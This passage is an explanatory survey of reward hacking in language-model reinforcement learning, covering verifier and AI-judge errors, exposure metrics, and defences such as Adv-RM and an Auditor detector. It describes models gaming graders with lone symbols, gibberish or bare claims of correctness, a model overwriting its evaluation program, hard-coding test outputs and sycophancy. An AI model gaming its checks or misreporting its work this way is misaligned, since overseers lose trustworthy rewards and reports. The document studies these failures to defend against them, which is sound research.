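Go should have been one of the easier cases. The rules determine who won, so the program can't learn from mistaken labels, and it can play as many training games as its developers have the computing power for. A reward model learns from limited and sometimes wrong human labels, for a task with no exact definition of success. On the other hand, an opponent needs only one winning strategy to beat a Go program, while a policy that occasionally exploits its reward model may do little harm. Most of the reliable new attacks were also variants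 of the circular attack. This suggests the flaws may belong to a manageable number of families, although training on some members of a family didn't protect the program from the rest.

### Image classifiers and the cost of robustness

Researchers have studied the problem longest in image classifiers, where tiny changes to pixels can make a network misidentify a picture. A standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each colour value by at most about 3% of its range. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reached roughly 45% accuracy under attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the record to 74%. Without an attack, accuracy on the same pictures was close to 100%.

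That is progress, but it took seven years on a small problem. Their estimates suggest that further scaling would bring slow gains and level off at about 90%. People would also reach only about 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer show what the label says. A reward model faces a much broader attack, because a policy can change any word in its answer and isn't limited to small changes to an answer that somebody has already judged.

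Robustness may also reduce ordinary accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove this for an artificial task. One feature gives the right answer with probability p, and an attacker can't change it. Many faint features together give the right answer almost every time, but the attacker can reverse them all. Any classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − δ then has an accuracy under attack of at most

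$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

If p is 95%, a classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack, while one with 99% accuracy without an attack has at most 19% under attack.

Reward models plausibly involve a similar tradeoff. Length, layout and tone can help predict which answer raters preferred, so a model that ignores them may do worse on ordinary comparisons. But a policy can change all three without improving the answer. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores made it less sensitive to rewording, but lowered its accuracy on the original RewardBench by 2 to 6 percentage points. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from shortcuts such as the boxed answers, in which case losing it did no harm.

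The theorem doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable in real tasks. *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that pictures from different categories in common image datasets are further apart than the changes an attacker may make. A classifier could therefore in principle be both accurate and robust, and the trade-off seen in practice would come from current training methods. No comparable measurement exists for reward models, partly because there is no agreed measure of distance between two answers.

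### Scale in language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied the effect of model size in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, first released in 2024. Without explicit safety training, larger language models weren't consistently harder to attack. Using more computing power for an attack steadily increased its success, even against models trained to resist attacks. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach the same robustness, but more computing power overall, because each example takes more computation to process in a larger model.

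In all the models studied, attackers gained more from additional computing power than defenders did. But the trend across sizes suggested that defenders might gain the advantage once models are large enough. This supports only cautious optimism, because it depends on extrapolation and on developers training for robustness as well as making models bigger.

Reward models may be easier to defend than these figures suggest. Developers decide how long a policy trains against a reward model and can stop when the policy's outputs start to look wrong, whereas an outside attacker can put as much effort as they like into an attack. Developers can also use a reward model larger than the policy.

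Letting an AI judge reason for longer before it grades may also help. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, OpenAI researchers Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models more time to think before they answered. Many attacks then succeeded less often, in some cases almost never, even though the models hadn't been trained against them, but there were important exceptions. A conventional reward model can't benefit from extra thinking time because it produces its score in a single pass.

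## Do checkable answers and AI judges avoid the problem?

A program that checks answers doesn't have a reward model's learned biases. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A verifier that compares the policy's final number with 5,050 gives no extra credit for length, lists or a confident tone. Developers turned to verifiers partly because they seemed hard to game. For short mathematical answers, that hope mostly holds. But every check covers only part of what developers want:

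| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | The final answer matches the answer key | Whether the reasoning is valid and the key is right |
| Formal proof | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement expresses the intended problem |
| Unit tests | The program works on the tested inputs | How it behaves on other inputs |
| Rubric with an AI judge | The judge credits the listed criteria | Whether the judge is right, and whether the criteria capture quality |

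### How good the checks are

Programs that check mathematical answers against a key rarely accept a wrong one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. The checkers more often rejected correct answers, about 14% of them on average, for instance when the policy wrote "180 minutes" and the key had "3 hours". They rejected a larger share of correct answers when the problems were harder or the models were stronger.

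A wrong rejection leaves a good answer unrewarded but doesn't reward a bad one. The policy may still adapt to it in odd ways. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, mention policies that switched to Chinese because the checker rejected English. They also mention a checker that wrongly accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. It would correctly reject 5,051 in the example above, but it would accept 20,101 as the sum of the numbers from 1 to 200, when the correct sum is 20,100.

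Formal proofs come closest to a perfect check. The policy writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies every step. But somebody must first translate the problem into that language, and they can make mistakes. For example, any statement about all even primes greater than 2 is true because no such numbers exist. A policy could prove such a statement and earn the reward without solving the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 faults, including statements that were true only because they applied to nothing and others that nobody could prove.

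Unit tests are a weaker check because they try only some inputs. In 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug-fixing tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. A policy in training doesn't necessarily find such gaps. Gupta and Joshi report a case where tests that accepted some wrong programs raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on other problems. The number of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps.

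The outcome was much worse for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that trained on programming problems in a setting where it could overwrite the program evaluating its solutions. By the end, it cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. In such experiments, the policy's first attempts to cheat often fail and it stops trying for a while, then succeeds later, most readily when honest solutions seldom earn a reward. Developers can close some of these loopholes easily. In tests of models using tools, better-protected graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering success on the tasks.

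### Random errors and learnable errors

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a verifier's errors depends less on how many there are than on whether the policy can learn to cause them. To see why random errors do less harm, suppose a verifier accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, whatever those answers look like. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one ρ⁺, so the difference is

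$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, a right answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.1. The difference, J, is 0.7. Only this difference matters, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. As long as J is positive, training still makes right answers more likely relative to wrong ones, but a smaller J slows it down. Flipping 40% of verdicts at random leaves a J of 0.2. At 50%, J is zero and the policy has nothing to learn from, and above 50%, training favours wrong answers.

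Experiments roughly agree. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python while independently flipping some of the unit tests' verdicts. With perfect verdicts, the model solved 20.8% of problems at the first attempt. At J = 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most of the errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong acceptances. Verifiers with the same J can therefore reduce accuracy by different amounts.

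Some models tolerated surprisingly noisy rewards. With the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard mathematics test, close to the 75.9% it reached without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J was still 0.4.

The most encouraging figures may also be misleading. On the same mathematics test, a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points from training on random rewards and 29.1 points from training on correct ones. The test problems may have been in its earlier training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for about 4%. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so part of the apparent tolerance could come from what these models had already learned.

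Suppose the verifier's only fault is that it always accepts one specific empty answer. Its false-positive rate may be tiny, because few wrong answers take that form. But the policy earns full reward every time it gives that answer, while its real attempts at a hard problem may succeed one time in five. If the verifier's errors were random instead, changing a wrong answer to a different wrong answer would not make it more likely to be accepted, so the policy would have nothing to exploit.

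Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi describe, deliberately planted such faults in a verifier for arithmetic problems. With a correct verifier, the policy reached 85.6% accuracy. When the verifier also rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it instead rewarded wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. A third fault, which gave the reward only half the time, did no such damage because correct answers earned more reward.

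Developers who know a verifier's error rates can correct for random errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) estimates how many rejections are wrong by sending about 10% of them to a small second verifier, then adjusts the advantages. The correction raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.2 with a checker that rejected certain formats, but added only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. Nobody has tested it on errors that a policy can learn to trigger, and its formula assumes that no such errors exist.

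### A more accurate verifier that was easier to fool

Developers can have a language model also judge answers, to recover the correct ones that rule-based checkers reject. This makes the check more flexible, but language models tend to make the more dangerous error of accepting wrong answers. In one comparison from the survey, an AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none.

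Huang and colleagues combined a rule-based checker, which graded every answer, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which reconsidered only the answers the checker rejected. A policy trained with this pair averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. Among the answers the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

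They expected the improved verifier to make training go better, and at first nothing looked wrong. After about 450 steps, the reward suddenly jumped, while true accuracy, which GPT-4o graded independently on the same answers, fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long gibberish. Its best average was 55.6%, barely better than with rules alone.

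The accuracy test didn't reveal the flaw because it included only genuine attempts at the problems. A verifier can become better at judging those attempts while becoming worse at rejecting text that doesn't attempt the problem. After fine-tuning, the verifier accepted 35% of answers that contained only a claim to be correct, up from 22%.

xVerify, a verifier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, held up better. It rejected nearly all of the empty answers that Huang and colleagues tried, and when they used it in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. They suggest that a claim of correctness can steer a verifier's written reasoning towards acceptance, and that a model trained only to give verdicts has less to distract it. This is a reason not to assume that a judge becomes safer when it reasons before grading. But the verifiers they compared in training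 were small, and among the general models they tested, the larger ones were usually harder to fool.

Before fine-tuning, the small model also accepted many empty answers, yet the policy never exploited this flaw. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy wasn't strong enough to find it.

### Which loophole a policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a more precise explanation. A policy can't be rewarded for an answer it never gives, so a flaw's danger depends on the policy as well as the judge. They define the exposure of a pattern as

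$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

where N is the number of responses per training step, p the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and FPR the judge's false-positive rate for it. Their runs used 32 problems with 8 responses each, so N was 256. Suppose the policy writes only "Thought process:" in 2% of its responses, and the judge accepts this as a correct answer 61% of the time. Then about five responses per step follow the pattern, and the judge rewards about three of them (256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1).

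Dividing exposure by N gives the pattern's contribution to the average error on the policy's own responses. For known patterns, exposure therefore measures the kind of error that local robustness limits.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The only reward came from an AI judge that compared each answer with the correct one. They studied 14 families of empty or evasive answers, including lone symbols, gibberish, bare claims of correctness and fake instructions to the grader. Before training, they measured how often each of seven judges accepted answers from each family.

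Only 19 of 174,760 responses sampled from the unmodified policy fell into any of the 14 families, which gives a total exposure below 0.03 even with a judge that accepts everything. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns, each at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%. They rotated the rates across three versions of the policy, so that a pattern the judge accepted was common in one version and rare in another.

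The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs, which lasted 300 steps each. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the pattern's false-positive rate multiplied by how often the policy writes it. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate was exploited first in only 6 of these runs, and the pattern the policy wrote most often in only 2. In 5 runs, the first pattern exploited ranked highest on neither measure alone.

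The result also explains the puzzle about the two verifiers. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both:

| | Fine-tuned verifier | Same model before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers | 97.9% | 93.3% |
| Accepts a lone opening brace | 63% | 13% |
| Accepts "Thought process:" | 61% | 37% |
| Runs on hard problems with exploitation | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

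With the less accurate verifier, exposure was high enough in only one of the three runs, and the policy exploited the verifier only in that run.

Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. The patterns that took over had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by then. A pattern rewarded three times a step would reach 400 rewards in about 130 steps, or fewer in practice, because each reward makes the pattern more common. At one reward a step, reaching 400 could take longer than the whole run. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over in the main runs, but 1.92 isn't a safe level, because a longer run would give less exposed patterns more time.

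The researchers then tried to remove loopholes by rejecting the pattern that the policy had exploited before. In two runs, the policy exploited another pattern only 10 and 20 steps later than it had exploited the first. Patching one known flaw at a time may therefore help little. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, developers fine-tuned a judge to reject many known exploits, which prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without the fine-tuning. But a new search still found text that the improved judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

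In several runs, a second pattern replaced the first because the judge accepted it more often. In three of these cases, the second pattern's exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46, so a developer who measured exposure only then would have identified the first problem but missed the second.

### Why hard problems are riskier

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. The reason lies in how GRPO compares responses within a group. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses, each accepted one gets an advantage of

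$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The 7 appears because the software divides by 7 instead of 8 when it calculates the variance. Each accepted answer gets an advantage of 1.6 if the judge accepts two of the eight, but only 0.7 if it accepts five. An undeserved reward therefore has more influence on a problem where few other answers are rewarded.

Tricks also have less advantage over honest answers on easy problems. On average, a pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and 65% of responses to easy ones. A trick that works 61% of the time is far better than the usual answer to a hard problem but slightly worse than the usual answer to an easy one, so training on easy problems makes it rarer. Lyu and colleagues could separate exploited patterns from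 unexploited ones even better when they replaced exposure with a score that accounts for how often the judge accepts other responses. The easy and hard problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

This is important because developers use reinforcement learning to teach models tasks the models can't yet do reliably. False rewards matter most on the problems that models can learn the most from.

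The evidence is strong, but only for a narrow setting. The 12 exploited runs started from just three small policies, which the researchers had taught the patterns. In the main runs, planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Six further runs planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure correctly identified the first one exploited every time. But the three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. A larger policy might develop a pattern that nobody planted, and researchers can't compute the exposure of a pattern they haven't thought of.

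Newer judges have fewer of the known flaws. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, still accepted a lone brace on 85% of problems but hardly any of the other patterns. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" 1.5% of the time and every other pattern less often. Lyu and colleagues didn't train against Qwen3.8-27B because they calculated that its exposure would be too low.

### Rubrics and open-ended answers

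When an AI judge grades a research report, medical advice or a short story by a rubric, the judge may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters, which a better judge can't fix. Gupta and Joshi describe training a model on medical tasks with a weak judge, during which the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. But when AI judges compared the responses without the rubric, they still preferred those of the untrained model on 78% of prompts.

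In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge so that they could study its errors separately. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and health questions. One judge graded each response by the rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the score if the response had a chosen feature: certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. The difference between the two scores was the part of the reward that came from the bias.

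The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. These are the results for the three biases it exploited on instruction-following:

| Rewarded feature | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began | Later score on a separate instruction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| A certain format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
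| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature is in successful and unsuccessful responses. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, so the odds of finding it in a successful response were about half those in an unsuccessful one. The policy found a bias sooner when the feature tended to accompany good work, presumably because rewards for good work strengthened the feature too. The empty answers in Lyu and colleagues' runs were different because they replaced good work. Six cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that the biases hardest to separate from good answers may also be the first to grow.

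How fast hacking spread after it began depended partly on how reliably the model could produce the feature involved. The format bias spread the slowest, and the model produced that format only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

On the instruction test, the model scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without an added bias. All three biased runs left it worse at following instructions than before training. On health questions, only the run that rewarded self-praise left it worse than before training. Scores on a general test graded by another AI judge often barely fell, perhaps because that judge also gave higher scores to the same features. Developers who evaluate a policy with a similar judge may therefore miss the damage.

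### OpenAI's guidelines for graders

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which describes what OpenAI thinks developers should show before they continue a large reinforcement-learning run. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

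The guidelines make the reward the first line of defence. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI advises developers to avoid rewarding hacks, to have both AI agents and people check the training tasks, and to tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. This advice is sensible given the experiments above and because rewarding cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour, though a grader can penalise only the exploits it recognises.

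OpenAI also says that automated graders shouldn't have access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. If a grader penalizes models for writing about their plans to cheat, training may produce models that cheat without writing about it. Developers would then lose one of their best ways to notice hacks that the grader missed.

OpenAI hasn't always managed to follow this rule. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses recent OpenAI models trained with some graders that could see the chain of thought. OpenAI was less worried about these incidents after analyzing them, and the reviewer mostly agreed. OpenAI still expects that enough training of this kind would make the chain of thought less informative.

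In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It said it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relied heavily on isolation and monitoring during training and considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

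## Which training methods make reward models more robust, and by how much?

Developers can make a reward model more robust by changing the comparisons it learns from, restricting its internal features or its scores, combining it with other reward models, or attacking it and training on the attacks that succeed. All of these methods are meant to reduce prediction error, and using them does not change rater error.

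### Comparisons that break a shortcut

In the invented dataset with 50 words per fact, a rule that counted facts and a rule that counted words fitted every comparison equally well. Suppose we add a comparison in which raters prefer an answer with 3 facts in 100 words to one with 2 facts in 400 words. The fact-counting rule scores the answers 3 and 2, and its loss is 0.31. The word-counting rule scores them 2 and 8, so it gives the raters' choice a probability of only 0.25%, and its loss is 6.0. Training on such pairs moves the reward model away from counting words.

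Researchers can collect these pairs only for shortcuts they already suspect. ODIN (2024) has a similar limitation, since it gives the reward model separate heads for length and quality and so deals only with length. RRM (2024) needs no list of shortcuts. It adds responses written for other prompts to the data and compares them with the prompt's own responses. For a question about the South African president, for example, a long, neatly formatted recipe loses to a short, relevant answer, so length and layout predict the label less well. But a rule that counts on-topic words would still fit the data, so on-topic padding could still earn a higher reward.

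*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* compared its method with RRM in reinforcement-learning runs and found RRM to be a strong baseline, though less stable than its method.

### Splitting the hidden state

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also try to remove shortcuts that nobody has named. Their reward model, CausalRM, works as follows:

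1. A language model turns the prompt and response into a hidden state, as usual.
2. An encoder converts the hidden state into two lists of numbers, one called causal and the other non-causal.
3. The reward head computes the score from the causal list alone, and a penalty limits how much information that list can carry.
4. Another head tries to predict the raters' choice from the non-causal list, while training adjusts the encoder to make that prediction fail.
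5. A decoder has to rebuild the hidden state from both lists, which stops the encoder from simply discarding information.

For mathematics, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO and checked its final answers against known solutions. InfoRM, one of the methods they compared, limits the information in the hidden state but doesn't split it. GoalRM changes the representation in another way.

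| Reward model | Comparisons ranked correctly | Policy's accuracy, familiar benchmarks | Policy's accuracy, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

The policy trained with CausalRM clearly beat the one trained with the standard reward model, but it beat GoalRM's by only 1.1 to 1.5 points. InfoRM ranked comparisons almost as well as the standard model, yet the policy scored about 19 points lower on the familiar benchmarks after training against it than before. A method can therefore barely change a reward model's accuracy and still make the policy much worse.

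The researchers also added a shortcut to dialogue data by putting the words "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained reward models on this data and tested them on answers where the phrase appeared in 30% of both the preferred and rejected answers. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the standard model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM.

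The design gives no reason to expect such a good result. Step 4 removes from the non-causal list whatever predicts the raters' choices, and a shortcut predicts them too. In the invented dataset, word count predicts every choice, so nothing in the procedure keeps it out of the causal list. The limit on information may account for much of the improvement, since InfoRM has that limit without the split and already avoided about two thirds of the loss. CausalRM seems useful, but it can't guarantee that the features on its causal list are causal.

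### Equal scores for paraphrases

Wu and colleagues, who built reWordBench, trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. Their data had human ratings instead of comparisons, and another language model wrote a paraphrase ỹ of each answer y. With s as the rating, training minimises the average of

$$(r(x,y)-s)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The first term fits the rating, and the second charges for any difference between the two scores. The researchers mostly set α to 10.

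On RewardBench's harder conversations, the changes in reWordBench cut the standard model's accuracy by 16.6 points and the new model's by 8.7. The smaller drop overstates the method's benefit, because slightly more than half of the difference comes from the new model's lower accuracy on the original answers (66.4% against 70.6%). On the changed answers, the new model scored 57.7%, compared with 54.1% for the standard model. On safety questions, the new model was less accurate on the changed answers as well, at 73.1% against 75.3%.

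The method also helped with changes that are unlike paraphrases. One such change adds the preferred answer to the prompt, followed by an instruction to ignore it. With this change, the standard model ranked 28% of pairs correctly, compared with 66% for the model trained with this method.

Wu and colleagues also drew 64 responses per prompt and kept the one each reward model scored highest. Two AI judges preferred the new model's picks to the standard model's in up to 59% of cases, and fine-tuning a policy on the picks gave similar results. Neither test used reinforcement learning, so no policy had many training steps in which to learn to exploit the reward model's remaining flaws.

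### Keeping scores near zero

Hong and colleagues blamed part of the problem on hidden states that spread out as training widens the gaps between scores. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a term to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i=1}^{|B|}\big[r(x_i,y_i^{w})+r(x_i,y_i^{l})\big]\right)^{2}$$

Here |B| is the number of pairs in a batch, yʷ and yˡ are the preferred and rejected answers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The bracket is the batch's average score, which Bradley-Terry does not constrain. The penalty pulls this average towards zero.

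The paper's explanation of the term doesn't match this formula. Hong and colleagues write that it pulls each score towards zero in proportion to its size. A penalty on the average squared score would do that, but this one pulls every score in the batch by the same amount. The penalty is zero for a pair with scores of +10 and −10, and 100λ for a pair with scores of 11 and 9. Over many random batches, the term therefore mostly discourages the model from scoring all the answers to one prompt high and all the answers to another low. The experiments may still be sound, but the reason for the improvement is less clear than the paper suggests.

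On RM-Bench, the test of subtle differences and style bias, the term shifted accuracy from easy pairs to hard ones:

| λ | Hard pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

This may be a good trade, because RM-Bench found that the resulting policy's performance correlates best with accuracy on hard pairs and hardly at all with accuracy on easy pairs.

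Hong and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against the version with λ = 0.001. Reinforcement learning shortened its answers by 40%, compared with 3% under a standard reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge and a correction for length, the policy won 9.02% of comparisons, while the policy trained on the standard model won 8.41%. The reported 7% gain in win rate is relative, and the absolute gain is only 0.6 percentage points. The standard model was a published Skywork checkpoint trained by other people, so the new term may not account for the whole difference.

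In a smaller experiment with a gold reward model, Hong and colleagues trained both the standard reward model and the new one themselves. The gold score stagnated in the second half of the run with the standard model but kept rising with the new one.

### Taking the lower of two scores

If two reward models make different mistakes, a developer can use one to catch the other's. Suppose two models, A and B, score three replies to the South African question:

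| Reply | True reward | Model A | Model B | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name, with advice to check | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Right name, four fabricated paragraphs | 0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.5 |
| Right name, padded into a long list | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

Used alone, Model A ranks the fabricated reply first. Averaging the two models' scores still ranks it above the good reply, because A's error is large even when halved. Taking the lower of the two scores ranks it last. But both models overrate the padded list by about the same amount, so it ranks first under both methods.

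Many researchers studied ensembles of reward models in 2023 and 2024. Some averaged the models' scores, and others subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. With two models and a multiple of 1, this gives the lower of the two scores. A related method, weight averaging, combines several reward models into one by averaging their parameters, and the result takes less compute to run than an ensemble. These methods slowed reward hacking but did not prevent it, partly because models trained on the same data tend to share errors.

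Disagreement also predicts quality poorly on ordinary text. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports a correlation of −0.05 between two models' disagreement and the gold score on responses from an untrained policy, compared with −0.70 on responses an attacker wrote to provoke disagreement. Penalising disagreement throughout a run may therefore add noise at first and help only once the policy writes strange text.

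### Adv-RM

The same paper, by researchers at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, uses disagreement to find bad responses for the reward model to learn from. The method, Adv-RM, is a loop:

1. Choose a reward model to attack and a second one to compare it with. Call their scores r₁ and r₂.
2. For each prompt, set a threshold T equal to the average r₁ of the starting policy's responses.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train an attacker, itself a language model. It earns r₁ − λr₂ for a response that scores above T on the first model, and much less for any other response.
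4. Keep the responses that pass the threshold and cause far more disagreement than the starting policy's responses do.
5. Pair each one, as the rejected answer, with an ordinary response of above-average score as the preferred answer.
6. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack that one.

The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, which reward the attacker mostly for finding text that the second model dislikes. With λ = 10, the fabricated reply in the table above earns the attacker 5.0 − 5.0 = 0, compared with −16.9 for the good reply and −25 for the padded one. The attacker would therefore choose the fabrication and avoid the padding, although rewarding padding is a real flaw in both models. Adv-RM can't find errors that its two reward models share, as its authors acknowledge.

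The method reliably finds bad answers that reward models score highly. One leading reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Four annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which text, judged 50 attacks on each model. They agreed that the reward model had ranked the pair wrongly in 79% to 100% of cases. Step 5 relies on this success rate instead of human labels, so some of the labels it adds are wrong.

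To test the repair, the researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on human comparisons, then trained policies against them. With Adv-RM, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a standard reward model. After two rounds of the loop, a newly trained attacker no longer succeeded. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, at 84.0% against 83.3%.

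In the experiment with a gold reward model, Adv-RM raised peak quality only slightly and mostly prevented the decline after it. Preventing that decline is still valuable because developers may stop a run too late. Adv-RM used about three times as much computing power as ordinary RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble each other.

### A detector beside the reward model

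*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, February 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a detector, the Auditor, to spot responses that exploit it. An attacking language model, the Hacker, learns to get high scores while avoiding detection. The Auditor uses the reward model's hidden state to estimate the probability A that a response is genuine. It is trained on answers that raters preferred and on Hacker outputs with suspiciously high scores, including old ones so that it can still detect earlier exploits.

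The Auditor then stays fixed while an ordinary policy trains on the reward

$$r(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

with γ set to 2 or 3. Among responses with similarly high scores, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. At γ = 2, a genuine response therefore keeps about 79% of its reward and an exploit about 4%. The formula needs positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number raises it.

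These results are for Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. An example of gaming is hard-coding the outputs needed to pass a visible test.

| Training | Sycophancy | Summary length (tokens) | Gaming of coding tests | Hidden coding tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
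| Standard reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 192 | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| Ensemble average | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most informative, because both defences learned from the same attacks. Beigi and colleagues' measurements suggest that the Auditor does better because the hidden state separates exploits from genuine answers that get the same score. A detector trained for that one distinction can use information that is missing from the score. Beigi and colleagues instead argue that retraining is a one-time fix which a policy can get around, while the Auditor checks the policy continuously. This explanation is less convincing, because the Auditor's parameters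 are also frozen and a retrained reward model also scores every response.

Even with the Auditor, the policy gamed the coding tests almost five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning. The detector recognised padding fairly well when trained on sycophancy, and vice versa. But when it was trained on either of those and tested on code gaming, or the reverse, it was only slightly better than chance at telling exploits from genuine work.

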